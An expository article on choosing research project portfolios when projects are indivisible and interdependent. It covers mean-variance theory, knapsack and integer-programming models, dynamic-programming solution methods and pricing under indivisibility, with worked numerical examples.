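# Choosing Research Projects That Cannot Be Split and Depend on One Another: Integer-Programming Models

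## What is the problem of choosing a research portfolio?

Research portfolio selection is the problem of deciding which candidate projects to fund when the budget will not cover them all. Government science agencies, company laboratories and charitable foundations all face it. Each project has a cost and a hoped-for value, and the funder either accepts or rejects it. The accepted projects make up the portfolio. The subject belongs mostly to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions under limited resources, though it borrows a good deal from finance.

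In the simplest version of the problem, a funder with budget b chooses among n projects, where project j costs cⱼ and has value vⱼ. The funder wants the set of projects with the highest total value among those whose total cost is at most b. Each project is either funded in full or not at all, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets, which is 16 for four projects, just over a million for twenty, and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. A committee can compare 16 sets by hand but not 10³⁰, which is why people use mathematical models.

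The models start from a finished list of candidate projects with estimated costs and returns. Robertson (1967), in *Formulation and Analysis of Optimization Models for Planning Capital Budgets*, divides a financial manager's work into three tasks: organising the search for and review of candidate investments, forecasting what each will cost and return, and allocating the money. His dissertation assumes the first two are done and addresses the third. Most of the literature on optimal selection does the same, though this is harder to justify for research than for factories and machines. Brandenburg and Stedry (1966), in *Planning and Budgeting in a Multiphase R&D Process*, list the way laboratories generate project ideas as one of the differences between research budgeting and ordinary capital investment. A model that selects the best set of projects from a list cannot detect that the best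 project was left off it.

Two further features of research complicate the choice of projects. Many projects are indivisible, meaning that they yield their value only if the funder pays for them in full. Projects also interact, in that one project's value, cost or feasibility may depend on which others the funder has chosen. The best-known theory of portfolios accounts for neither feature, but it is the natural place to start because much of the vocabulary comes from it.

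### The mean-variance model

The theory goes back to Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, a fifteen-page article about stocks and bonds. An investor divides a sum of money among N securities. Let Xᵢ be the fraction of the money that goes into security i. The fractions, or weights, sum to one, and none of them is negative (Markowitz rules out short sales, which are bets against a security). The return on each dollar in security i is uncertain, with expected value μᵢ. The expected return of the whole portfolio is then a weighted sum:

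E = X₁μ₁ + X₂μ₂ + … + X_Nμ_N

Markowitz rejects the rule that an investor should simply maximize E, because it never gives a reason to diversify, and he considered diversification both common and sensible. E is a weighted average of the securities' expected returns, so it is largest when all the money is in the security with the highest expected return. If several securities tie for the highest, splitting the money among them gives the same E as putting it all in any one of them.

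So he added a second quantity, the variance of the return, which is the expected squared deviation from the mean and serves as the measure of risk. The variance of a portfolio depends on how its securities move together. For any two securities i and j, the covariance σᵢⱼ is the expected product of their deviations from their own means, which equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. The covariance matrix is the table of all these numbers, with each security's own variance on the diagonal. The variance of the portfolio adds up every entry of the table, each multiplied by the two weights concerned:

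V = Σᵢ Σⱼ XᵢXⱼσᵢⱼ

An investor can raise her expected return and reduce her risk by buying some of a riskier share. Suppose that one share has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, that another has 6% and 10%, and that the two are uncorrelated. If an investor who holds only the second share moves a fifth of her money into the first, her expected return rises from 6% to 6.8%. Her variance becomes 0.2² × 0.2² + 0.8² × 0.1² = 0.008, so her standard deviation falls from 10% to about 8.9%. If the shares were perfectly correlated, the same move would raise her standard deviation to 12%.

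This is why the number of holdings is a poor measure of a portfolio's safety. In Markowitz's example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size spread across railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. The investor also cannot rely on the law of large numbers to average the risk away, because returns are too closely correlated.

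A portfolio is efficient if no other portfolio offers the same or a higher expected return with less variance, or a higher expected return with no more variance. Plotting expected return (E) against variance (V) for all the efficient portfolios gives a curve that later works, including *The Birth of Portfolio Theory* (2024), call the efficient frontier. The model leaves the investor to choose the point on the curve whose balance of return and risk suits her.

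This approach rests on two assumptions. The first is that investors can divide their money as finely as they like. With three securities, for example, the possible portfolios fill a triangle, and the efficient ones form a chain of straight segments across it or along its edges, so any mix of two efficient portfolios on the same segment is also efficient. The second is that the return on a security does not depend on what else the investor holds, which Markowitz states in a footnote as a condition of his argument against maximising return alone. Both assumptions are reasonable for a modest buyer of shares, but research projects often violate both.

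The model also requires believable values for every μᵢ and σᵢⱼ. Markowitz suggested calculating tentative figures from past returns and then letting experienced people adjust them, but he acknowledged that he had only begun to study this problem. The difficulty remains even in finance. According to *Portfolio Optimization* (Palomar, 2024), Markowitz's idea is still central to the field, but most practitioners combine the plain version with rules of thumb or avoid it altogether.

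### Linear programs, integer programs and the knapsack

The other family of models comes from mathematical programming, where "program" has the old sense of a plan. A linear program is the problem of finding values for some variables that make a weighted sum of them as large (or as small) as possible, subject to limits on weighted sums of the same variables. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hours of machine time to split between two experiments. The first yields 3 units of data per hour but can use at most 60 hours, and the second yields 2 units per hour. If the experiments get y and z hours, the laboratory wants to maximise 3y + 2z subject to y + z ≤ 100 and y ≤ 60, with neither variable negative. The best split is 60 hours for the first experiment and 40 for the second, though fractions of an hour would also have been allowed.

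The closely related mean-variance model is a quadratic program rather than a linear one, because the formula for V multiplies weights by one another.

An integer program is an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. The most useful case for a research funder is the yes-or-no variable, which can take only two values. Let xⱼ = 1 if the funder accepts project j and xⱼ = 0 if not. The product cⱼxⱼ is then the full cost of an accepted project and zero for a rejected one, and vⱼxⱼ works the same way for value. With this device the bare decision becomes two lines of algebra:

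maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ b, with every xⱼ equal to 0 or 1

This is the knapsack problem, named after a hiker who must choose which whole items, of different weight and usefulness, to pack in a bag of limited capacity. If the funder has a separate spending limit for each year, or a second scarce resource such as laboratory space, each additional limit adds an inequality of the same form.

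The knapsack's xⱼ means something different from Markowitz's Xᵢ. Xᵢ is a share of the investor's money, and since the shares sum to one, the investor always places the whole amount. xⱼ is a decision about whether to fund a project at a price somebody else has set. The knapsack's budget is only a ceiling, so the best portfolio may well leave some money unspent. The basic knapsack also has no variance term. Each project has a single value, which must be an average over the possible outcomes if success is uncertain.

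If we let xⱼ take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1, the knapsack problem becomes an ordinary linear program, called its linear relaxation. Here xⱼ = 0.4 means paying 40% of the cost of project j and receiving 40% of its value, which is impossible if the project is indivisible. The relaxation is still useful because linear programs are much easier to solve. It also allows every portfolio of whole projects, along with many fractional ones, so its best value is an upper bound on what any portfolio of whole projects can achieve. If its solution contains no fractions, that solution is also optimal for the original problem.

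### A small example

A funder has a budget of, say, $10 million and four candidate projects. Each project's value is measured on a common scale that the funder trusts, and for now the projects do not affect one another.

| Project | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

Funding all four projects would cost 20, twice what the funder has. As a knapsack problem, the task is to maximise 12x_A + 9.5x_B + 9x_C + 5x_D subject to 6x_A + 5x_B + 5x_C + 4x_D ≤ 10, with each variable 0 or 1. Funding only C and D, for instance, means setting x_C = x_D = 1 and the other two to 0. That portfolio costs 9, has a value of 14, and leaves 1 unspent.

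The last column is the table's closest equivalent to the return on a share. The projects happen to be listed in order of this figure, and most people would probably first try funding them from the top down until the money runs out. Two American academics recommended roughly this method to companies in the 1950s.

### Where the models came from

The integer-programming approach grew out of capital budgeting, the study of how a firm should choose among factories, machines and other large investments. By the early 1950s, Joel Dean had popularised the advice to rank investments by their internal rate of return, the discount rate at which an investment's receipts exactly cover its outlays. In *Three Problems in Rationing Capital*, Lorie and Savage (1955) asked what a firm should do when it knows its cost of capital, when it has a fixed sum to spend, as a research funder does, and when some of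 its options exclude one another. According to Robertson, for a fixed sum in a single budget period they recommended ranking projects by present value per dollar of outlay and accepting them in that order until the next one would exceed the budget.

For several periods, they proposed a cleverer method. The firm sets a price on each period's money, charges every project for the money it would use, and accepts the projects whose value exceeds the charge. It then adjusts the prices by trial and error until the accepted projects fit the budgets. The four-project example needs only one price. At 1.5 per unit of budget, project D is rejected because its value of 5 is less than its charge of 6, while A, B and C are accepted. Those three together cost 16, which is more than the budget, so the firm has to raise the price.

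Robertson was unimpressed by how Lorie and Savage handled dependence, since they treated any two projects as either independent or mutually exclusive. But he granted that by raising the subject they had invited the use of mathematical programming. Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Merton Miller brought linear programming to company budgets in 1959. H. Martin Weingartner then applied it directly to the Lorie-Savage problems in his doctoral dissertation, which became the book *Mathematical programming and the analysis of capital budgeting problems* (1963).

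Weingartner began with the relaxed version, in which a firm may accept any fraction of a project, and argued that its solution comes close to the exact one. He then required the variables to be 0 or 1 and solved the problem with cutting planes, Ralph Gomory's method of adding constraints that rule out fractional solutions but keep all the whole-number ones. This showed that the prices Lorie and Savage told firms to find by trial and error do not exist in some cases, Robertson reports. Weingartner nevertheless went back to linear programming for most of the rest of the book, because he found the integer methods of the time costly to run and their results hard to interpret.

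Within three years there was a small literature. Kaplan (1966), in *Solution of the Lorie-Savage and Similar Integer Programming Problems*, revived the use of prices (Lagrange multipliers) as a simpler alternative to the integer algorithms. Weingartner (1966), in *Capital Budgeting of Interrelated Projects*, surveyed methods for projects that exclude or depend on one another, a problem he called important and generally neglected. The survey treats research and development budgets as a case with its own interrelationships, and it includes computer code for a knapsack problem with several budgets.

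By then, research managers had started to use these tools. In 1965 A. G. Beged-Dov published an integer-programming model for assigning research and development projects in a large company. *Computational Experience with Variants of the Balas Algorithm* applied a search method that Egon Balas had published, also in 1965, to a research budget spread over several periods, with unspent money carried forward. The model maximised the value of the contracts that the firm expected to win and treated the projects as independent. Brandenburg and Stedry, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, dropped the assumption of independence. Their integer program covers both research projects, which produce information, and the development projects that this information makes feasible. One research project may make several development projects feasible, or none.

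## Why can a research project not be treated like a share?

Markowitz assumed an investor who buys shares in a large market. She can buy almost any amount of a share, earns the same return on every dollar she puts into it, and does not change the company by investing. She can also look up years of past prices and sell tomorrow. Some of these assumptions fail badly for research and others only mildly. Buzzacchi (2022), in *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding*, concludes that agencies awarding research grants can borrow financial techniques only in specific cases and with several caveats.

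### Fractions of a project

Suppose two shares have the same expected return and the same variance σ², and their returns are uncorrelated. If an investor puts half her money in each, the variance of her return is ¼σ² + ¼σ² = ½σ², and her expected return stays the same.

A funder with $10 million might be choosing between two clinical trials rather than two shares. Each trial costs $10 million and needs all of it, because a trial with half the patients would be too small to detect the effect. Each fully funded trial has an independent 50% chance of producing a result worth $30 million, so funding one gives an expected value of $15 million. If the funder splits the money equally, both trials are certain to fail, so the expected value and variance are both zero. The mean-variance formulas would wrongly give the split an expected value of $15 million and half the variance of funding one trial.

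A funder with $20 million can still diversify by paying for both trials in full. Buzzacchi calculates that, for identical, independent and equally expensive projects, the standard deviation of the return per dollar is 29% lower with two projects than with one, 55% lower with five and 68% lower with ten. But good proposals are in limited supply, so a funder who picks the best ones first lowers the average quality of the portfolio with every project she adds, which offsets some of the benefit of diversifying.

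A project is often indivisible because of its equipment or staff. In *MILP for selecting portfolio of R&D projects in public organizations*, Arratia Martínez and López Irarragorri contrast resources that come as a unit, such as a team, a machine or an installation, with money, which a funder can hand out in any amount between a minimum and a maximum. Although the money can be divided, 40% of the price of an electron microscope does not buy 40% of a microscope. Set-up costs have a milder effect. If a laboratory must spend $2 million on equipment before its first measurement, the first $2 million yields no results, but further spending may then buy them at a steady rate.

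The evidence for a minimum team size is not strong. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, modelled academic groups as systems in which interactions between members matter more than the members' average ability, and estimated critical sizes for many fields. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), which applies the model to British groups in statistics and operational research, distinguishes a lower critical mass, which a group needs to survive in the long term, from an upper one, beyond which quality rises more slowly with size. It does not describe a threshold at which quality suddenly improves. *Academic research groups* (2015), which uses the same model, acknowledges that several analyses of citation counts found no critical mass, and puts the critical mass for one subject at one or two people. Quality may also affect size, since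 good groups tend to grow. All of this work concerns standing groups rather than single projects, so a funder should ask each applicant what the minimum is and why.

### Return per dollar

In the mean-variance model, each dollar in a security earns the same return whether the investor holds ten dollars of it or ten thousand. An indivisible project violates this assumption in the extreme, because it returns nothing unless it is fully funded. In less extreme violations, each additional dollar earns more than the last.

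One argument for expecting this in research comes from the economics of information. In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed, in a fairly general model, that the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that, because free information never makes a decision-maker worse off, its value must start flat and then rise at an increasing rate over some range, unless the information is useless.

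Suppose a doctor will switch to a new drug only if she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be better than the old one, and she currently puts the chance at 30%. A pilot study that could raise this to at most 40% cannot change what she prescribes, so it is worthless to her. A larger trial that could raise it to 60% has some value because it could lead her to switch.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. He measures it by how far an experiment can be expected to move beliefs, and assumes the decision-maker gets the most useful experiment of each size. The first bit of information then has positive value, and each further bit is worth no more than the last, because a small amount of information can be a small chance of a decisive answer. A 1% chance of learning for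 certain which drug is better is worth 1% as much as certainty. If the doctor instead gets the least useful experiment of each size, the first bit is almost always worthless again.

The experiments that scientists can run determine which version applies to a funder. Some exploratory work resembles Whitmeyer's favourable case because it is cheap and has a small chance of settling a question. A clinical trial does not, since nobody can buy a 1% chance of its result for 1% of its price.

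### Spending that changes the project

Spending on a technology often improves it, whereas an ordinary investor who buys a share does not make the company better at its business. In *Wright meets Markowitz*, Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017) study how this difference affects portfolio theory. They use Wright's law, the empirical pattern that a technology's unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. Most published estimates of that percentage lie between 5% and 40%.

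Suppose unit cost falls by 20% each time total output doubles, and that two technologies have each produced one unit at a cost of $100. A planner can afford to produce six more units. If she makes three of each, both technologies reach a total of four units, which is two doublings, and both unit costs fall to $64. If she makes all six with one technology, its total reaches seven and its unit cost falls to about $53. Concentrating production achieves a lower unit cost, but she takes a much greater risk that the technology she chose will turn out to get cheaper only slowly.

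Way and colleagues model a planner who faces this trade-off and dislikes both high expected costs and variance. When learning is weak, the best portfolio can be a balanced mix, as in Markowitz. When learning is strong, there can be two good portfolios, each concentrated on a different technology, and an even split is then worse than either. A small change in one estimate can then move the best choice from one to the other. Markowitz's result still holds if there is no learning, or if future demand is too small for learning to matter.

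What I find most useful here is that the planner can divide her spending however she likes. 

The mean-variance model would therefore not suit research projects even if they were divisible. However, the model of Way and colleagues is purely theoretical, and Wright's law describes the cost of producing things like aircraft, so applying it to research is partly an analogy. Finance also has exceptions, since a very large order raises the price the buyer pays for a share, and an investor who already holds a lot of one asset has more reason to study it, which can encourage her to specialise.

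### Payoffs that do not add up

Two shares with an expected value of $5 each have a combined expected value of $10. The expected values of research projects often don't add up this way. Buzzacchi recalls that John Nash and Ennio De Giorgi independently solved the same open problem about partial differential equations at about the same time, using different methods. He argues that funding both projects would have been a sensible way to reduce the risk of leaving the problem unsolved.

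When two mathematicians work on the same problem, a second proof adds much less than the first. Suppose a solution is worth 10 and each mathematician has an independent 50% chance of finding one. Each project alone has an expected value of 5, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, so the pair is worth 7.5 rather than 10. Other projects are worth more together than apart, such as a piece of research and the development project it makes feasible.

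A covariance matrix cannot represent either case. Covariances affect only the variance, and the expected return is still a weighted sum of the individual expected returns. In the example, the two outcomes are independent, so their covariance is zero, but the sum is still wrong by 2.5.

### Missing prices

A research project usually happens once, so it has none of the past returns that Markowitz suggested starting from. Buzzacchi adds that no market prices it, so the funder has to rely on experts beforehand and cannot measure its value precisely afterwards. The funder can look at how similar projects turned out, but mostly through proxies such as papers, patents and citations. The number of judgements also grows quickly with the number of proposals. A hundred proposals have 4,950 pairwise covariances, and reviewers find it hard to say how closely the outcomes of two projects in different fields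 are linked.

The lack of a market for research proposals also means that a funder cannot assume riskier proposals offer higher expected returns, as an investor in an efficient market roughly can with shares. If a share combines high risk with a low expected return, its price falls until the expected return is high enough to attract buyers. The cost of a bad research proposal does not fall in this way, because it depends on salaries and equipment.

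Investors can also watch the price of a share they do not own. In the research-funding problem in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2024), the funder learns a project's cost and return only by undertaking it, so waiting tells her nothing about projects she has not started. She has one budget for two years, and a project she starts in the second year yields only a fraction of the return it would have yielded if started in the first.

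### Selling and stopping

An investor who regrets buying a share can sell it, perhaps at a loss, but a funder who regrets a research project usually gets nothing back. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, gives drug development as an example of such sunk spending, because the results are specific to the firm or industry that paid for them. The funder may still be able to stop the project partway, and Pindyck shows that this option can change whether the project is worth starting.

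In his example, the first phase of a project costs $1 and has a 50% chance of completing it. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. Completion pays $2.8. A funder who had to commit to finishing the project should decline, because the expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = $3 is more than the payoff. If she can stop after the first phase, she should do so whenever the second is needed, since it would cost $4 to gain $2.8. Her expected gain is then 0.5 × 2.8 − 1 = $0.4, so the first phase is worth funding.

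This qualifies the claim that part of the money buys nothing, because here a third of the expected cost buys a first phase that has value of its own and that the funder can treat as a separate project. Buzzacchi notes that venture capitalists routinely release money in stages, while granting agencies mostly commit it at the start. The option to stop also changes how risks combine. According to *A Real Options Perspective On R&D Portfolio Diversification* (2009), a portfolio of projects that the funder can abandon has a fundamentally different risk from a portfolio of projects it has committed to unconditionally, so traditional diversification strategies need to be reconsidered.

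### When a continuous model is good enough

Shares are not perfectly divisible either. An investor with $100,000 who wants to put 7.03% of it in a $50 share would need 140.6 shares. She buys 141 and ends up with 7.05%, a difference too small to matter. Rounding also matters little to a funder with $200 million who awards grants of $200,000. She makes about a thousand grants, each 0.1% of the budget, so the rounding error is far smaller than the error in any estimate of what the grants will achieve. But a funder with $10 million and a list of $5 million projects can fund only two, one or none.

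The relevant budget is the one the decision-maker can draw on. If the large funder divides her $200 million equally among fifty panels, each panel has $4 million, and a single grant takes 5% of that. But a funder deciding how much to give each field, rather than which proposals to accept, can often treat an extra researcher or a small grant as a divisible unit. The weights then describe fields, and the continuous model may suit them quite well.

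Small projects are not enough, though, because value must also rise smoothly with spending, without the increasing returns that made concentration attractive in the technology example. *Balancing and optimizing a portfolio of R&D projects* (2001) compares several plausible assumptions about the value of a partly funded project. Its examples suggest that the relationship is generally non-linear, but nobody had established the right formula. For practical reasons, the paper favors the linear version, in which half the funding yields half the value. This version gave reasonable results on a test problem based on General Motors' selection process, which I would read as evidence about one company's projects.

 

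Partial funding can help where it is feasible. Arratia Martínez and López Irarragorri generated 15 test problems with 100 projects each and raised the minimum grants in steps until they equalled the maximum, leaving only all-or-nothing funding. As flexibility shrank, the best portfolios contained fewer projects and had less impact. This is unsurprising, because a funder with fewer options cannot do better, but the size of the loss is unclear. The paper's text reports 5.32% fewer projects and 2.61% less impact with no flexibility left, but its tables show 32.7% fewer projects and 13.8% less impact with 99% of the flexibility gone.

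### What survives

A funder can still diversify when large projects rule out continuous weights or interactions between projects rule out additive payoffs. *Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation* (2024) proposes attracting investment to rare-disease research, which struggles to get it, by spreading the risk over a diversified set of projects. This requires many projects whose outcomes are not too closely correlated, but every one of them can be indivisible.

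Buzzacchi gives an example with three projects of equal cost, each of which the agency must fund in full or reject. Projects A and B have expected returns of 1.00 and 0.95, but they use similar methods and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. Project C has an expected return of 0.70, and its returns are uncorrelated with B's. An agency that ranks proposals by expected return and can afford two will choose A and B. Choosing B and C instead lowers the average expected return from 0.975 to 0.825, but it also lowers the standard deviation from about 0.27 to 0.17. A sufficiently cautious agency would therefore prefer B and C.

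This calculation assumes that the projects' returns can be added together, even though Buzzacchi illustrates it with three projects that pursue the same goal. If the funder needs only one success, correlation matters even when she is indifferent to risk. In the two mathematicians example, the pair is worth 7.5 if their outcomes are independent, but only 5 if they always succeed or fail together.

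## What changes when a project must be funded whole or not at all?

A funder has a budget of 10 (in millions of dollars) and four projects to choose from. A costs 6 and is worth 12, B costs 5 and is worth 9.5, C costs 5 and is worth 9, and D costs 4 and is worth 5. If she could buy fractions of projects, she would choose them in order of value per unit of cost, highest first. She would spend 6 on A and the remaining 4 on four fifths of B, for a total value of 12 + 0.8 × 9.5 = 19.6.

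When projects must be funded whole, she cannot fund four fifths of B. If she stops at the first project she cannot afford, as Lorie and Savage advised, she funds only A, which is worth 12, and leaves 4 unspent. If she instead skips B and C and adds D, she spends the whole budget of 10 and raises the value to 17. Her best choice is B and C, which also cost 10 together but are worth 18.5, even though this leaves out A, the top-ranked project. The other affordable pairs, B with D and C with D, are worth 14.5 and 14.

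The best portfolio therefore leaves out A, the project with the highest value per unit of cost. Choosing A instead of B adds 2.5 in value but costs 1 more, so the remaining budget covers D but not C, and D is worth 4 less than C.

### Funding down a list

The best portfolio also changes abruptly with the budget. The last column of this table gives the value of the linear relaxation, in which the funder can fund fractions of projects.

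| Budget | Best portfolio | Value | Gain from the last unit of budget | Value with fractions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | A | 12 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 7 | A | 12 | 0 | 13.9 |
| 8 | A | 12 | 0 | 15.8 |
| 9 | B, D | 14.5 | 2.5 | 17.7 |
| 10 | B, C | 18.5 | 4 | 19.6 |
| 11 | A, B | 21.5 | 3 | 21.5 |
| 12 | A, B | 21.5 | 0 | 23.3 |
| 13 | A, B | 21.5 | 0 | 25.1 |
| 14 | B, C, D | 23.5 | 2 | 26.9 |

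Project A drops out of the best portfolio when the budget reaches 9, returns at 11 and drops out again at 14. Many funders rank their proposals and fund them in order until the money runs out, so a larger budget can only add projects. A single ranking can produce at most one of the best portfolios at 9, 10 and 11, because each contains a different pair of projects.

Skipping projects the funder cannot afford helps a little. The order B, A, C, D then gives the best portfolio at budgets of 9, 10 and 11, but at 6 she would fund B instead of A. No order works for every budget. With a budget of 6 she can afford any one project but no two, so she funds the first on the list, which must be A to give the best portfolio. With a budget of 10 she would again fund A first, although the best portfolio excludes it.

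According to the thesis *Prioritization via stochastic optimization*, academics tend to dismiss ranked lists because they ignore dependencies between activities, while practitioners sometimes distrust optimal portfolios because changing the problem's parameters can alter the selection. The table supports the practitioners' concern. When the budget rises, D drops out of the selection, so a manager who had already promised money to B and D would have to withdraw D's grant.

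A journal article with the same title optimises the list itself, taking account of the uncertainty and the portfolio that the list will produce. If budgets of 6 and 10 are equally likely, for example, ranking the four projects by value per unit of cost yields 12 or 17, an average of 14.5. The best list headed by B yields 9.5 or 18.5, an average of 14. A funder who could wait to learn her budget would average 15.25. So the ordinary ranking is the best list in this case, but committing to it before she knows the budget lowers her average by 0.75.

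She should also check that the budget is really fixed. A and B together cost 11, so one more unit of budget would raise her portfolio's value from 18.5 to 21.5. Weingartner and Ness (1966), in *Methods for the Solution of the Multi-Dimensional 0/1 Knapsack Problem*, acknowledge that a linear program may be more appropriate than the whole-project model when budget limits are not entirely rigid.

### A budget for every year

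Most research projects need money for several years, and most funders receive their money a year at a time. Let cₜⱼ be the cost of project j in year t, and let bₜ be that year's budget. With T years, the problem becomes:

maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

subject to cₜ₁x₁ + cₜ₂x₂ + … + cₜₙxₙ ≤ bₜ for each year t = 1, …, T, with every xⱼ equal to 0 or 1

The timing of costs can change the choice even when the totals stay the same. Suppose the funder gets 5 this year and 5 next year. A needs 3 in each year, D needs 2 in each, B needs 2 and then 3, and C needs 4 and then 1. Together, B and C would now cost 6 in the first year, so she cannot fund both, and the best portfolio is A and D, worth 17.

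If the funder may carry unspent money into the second year, the model needs one more variable, s, for the amount carried forward. The first year's costs plus s must not exceed b₁, and the second year's costs must not exceed b₂ + s. *Computational Experience with Variants of the Balas Algorithm* allows for carrying money forward in this way. Doing so would not make it possible to fund B and C here, because the shortage comes in the first year.

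Weingartner and Ness solved such problems by dynamic programming. Their program processes the projects one at a time and keeps a list of the sets that might still lead to the best portfolio. Each new project could double the list, since the funder can either add it to each set already there or leave it out. The program shortens the list by deleting any set that exceeds a budget or is dominated, meaning that another set is worth at least as much and costs no more in any year.

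The original example, with its single budget of 10, shows how much this saves. After the program has considered A and B, the list contains the empty set, B alone and A alone, because A and B together cost too much. C alone costs the same as B and is worth less, so the program deletes it. This is safe because the funder could add the same later projects to B and get a better result. B with C goes on the list, but A with C is too expensive. When the program considers D, it deletes A with D, because B with C dominates it at the same cost of 10. The final list has six sets: the empty set, D, B, A, B with D, and B with C. One run gives the best portfolio for every budget up to 10. With several yearly budgets, fewer sets drop out, because a set can dominate another only if it costs no more in every year.

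The linear relaxation speeds up the search by providing a floor as well as an upper bound. The floor is the value of the affordable portfolio left after dropping the fractional projects from the relaxation's solution. The program can then delete any set that would fall short of the floor even if the funder could add all the remaining projects for free. In the four-project example, A with D gives a floor of 17. After the program has considered A and B, the empty set could gain at most C and D, worth 14, so the program can delete it. With these deletions, the final list no longer includes the runners-up or the best portfolios for smaller budgets.

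Weingartner and Ness tested their program on two problems from industry, each with two budgets. The smaller one had 28 projects and therefore about 268 million possible sets. An early version of the program, without the floor, took 731 seconds and never held more than 2,443 sets at once. With the floor, and with the most valuable projects first, it held at most 25 sets and took 1.8 seconds. With the same floor but a bad order, it took 214 seconds. The program ran on a time-shared IBM computer at MIT, and the user could change the order from a terminal during the calculation.

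The larger problem had 105 projects. When both budgets were $3,000, enough for 86 of them, the fastest run took 31 seconds. The program could also solve the problem with budgets of $500, because few sets of projects were affordable. With budgets of $2,000, the list of sets grew so long that Weingartner and Ness had to stop the run.

### How much value indivisibility costs

In the four-project example, the funder gets 18.5 instead of 19.6 because she cannot fund part of a project, a loss of nearly 6%. With more and smaller projects, the percentage loss is usually much lower because the relaxation splits very few of them.

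If projects can be partly funded and there is only one budget, the best plan never needs to split more than one project. If two projects were each partly funded, the funder could move money from the one with the lower value per unit of cost to the other until the first had nothing or the second was fully funded. This would raise the total value, or leave it unchanged if the two ratios were equal.

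Weingartner and Ness note that with T budgets, the relaxation needs at most T fractional projects. A similar argument explains why. Suppose there are three fractional projects and two yearly budgets. The funder can adjust the three fractions without changing her spending in either year, because she has three quantities to vary and only two equations to satisfy. She can also make the same adjustment in reverse. Total value changes at a constant rate as she does so, so at least one of the two directions does not reduce it. She moves in that direction until one of the fractions reaches 0 or 1. She can repeat this as long as there are more fractional projects than budgets.

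Dropping the fractional projects therefore loses less than the full value of T projects, and the best portfolio of whole projects loses no more than that. If a funder makes a thousand grants of roughly equal value from five yearly budgets, dropping the fractional ones loses at most about 0.5% of the total value. The guarantee is almost worthless to a funder who can afford only two projects.

Frank (1966), in *Integer Programming, Marginal Revenue Productivity and Pricing of Resources*, obtains a similar bound for activities that can run at any whole-number level. Under certain conditions, the difference between the relaxed and whole-number values stays below a fixed amount however large the resources become, so it shrinks towards zero as a share of a growing total.

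The two industrial problems fit this pattern. In the 28-project problem with budgets of $600, Weingartner and Ness got a portfolio worth $139,508 by dropping the fractional projects, which was 1.3% below the best possible value of $141,278. In the 105-project problem with budgets of $3,000, the same method gave $1,094,591, which was 0.08% below the best possible value of $1,095,444. Two problems are not much evidence, but the reasoning does not depend on them. It does require counting every additional limit, since a rule about laboratory space or the minimum share for each field can produce another fractional project. It also assumes that the projects do not interact. If other projects need the one the funder drops, she may lose far more than its own value.

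### What another million is worth

A linear program also gives each budget a shadow price, the value that one more unit of it would add. In the relaxed four-project example, an eleventh unit would go to finishing B, which returns 1.9 per unit, so the shadow price is 1.9. When projects are divisible, a foundation can use this price to delegate decisions to panels. As in Lorie and Savage's method, each panel accepts any project worth more than its charge, and together their choices form the best portfolio, apart from projects exactly at the margin.

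With whole projects this can fail. At a price of 1.9 per unit, A is worth 0.6 more than its charge, B breaks even, and C falls short by 0.5. No other price leads the panels to choose B and C either, because they will accept C only at 1.8 or less and reject A only at 2 or more. If the foundation looks for a price by trial and error, the panels spend 6 when the price is between 1.9 and 2 and 11 when it is just below 1.9, but no price gets them to spend exactly 10.

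Gomory and Baumol (1960), in *Integer programming and pricing*, examined how far prices could still be used when projects are indivisible. The constraints that Gomory's cutting-plane method adds to the relaxation also have shadow prices, which Gomory and Baumol reassigned to the original resources. O'Neill, Sotkiewicz and colleagues (2001) explain in *Equilibrium Prices in Markets With Nonconvexities* that activities in use then make zero profit, but a resource that is not scarce may still have a positive price. Klevorick and Alcaly (1966), in *A Note on the Dual Prices of Integer Programs*, proposed a correction but showed that the corrected method may not be entirely satisfactory either. Gomory and Baumol also recognised that some efficient plans have no supporting prices, as with B and C.

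Scarf (1994), in *The Allocation of Resources in the Presence of Indivisibilities*, gives a well-known example with two kinds of factory. A Smokestack plant costs 53 to build and makes up to 16 units at 3 each. A High Tech plant costs 30 to build and makes up to 7 units at 2 each. The cheapest way to make 61 units is to build three Smokestack plants and two High Tech plants, with one Smokestack plant making only 15 units. At full capacity, a unit costs about 6.31 from a Smokestack plant and 6.29 from a High Tech plant. If the price is 6.31, the Smokestack plant that is one unit short loses money, while High Tech plants are profitable and more firms will want to build them. If the price is 6.29, every Smokestack plant loses money. So no single price per unit leads firms to build the cheapest combination. Scarf proposes testing a plan by its quantities instead, by comparing it directly with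 a limited set of alternative plans.

The relaxation's shadow price is also a poor guide to how much value a larger budget would add. Suppose a donor offers the funder an eleventh unit on condition that it adds at least 2.5 in value. If the funder relied on the shadow price of 1.9, she would turn the offer down, but the unit would add 3. A twelfth and a thirteenth would then add nothing. Frank points out that the marginal value of an indivisible resource need not fall steadily as the amount increases, and that the Gomory-Baumol prices do not measure this value.

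His remedy is two prices, a lower one for resources already in the plan and a higher one for any beyond it. In the example, the funder has no reason to give up part of her 10 if she gets about 1.6 or less for each unit, and no reason to seek more if each extra unit costs at least 3. Between those figures, she could not decide from either price alone.

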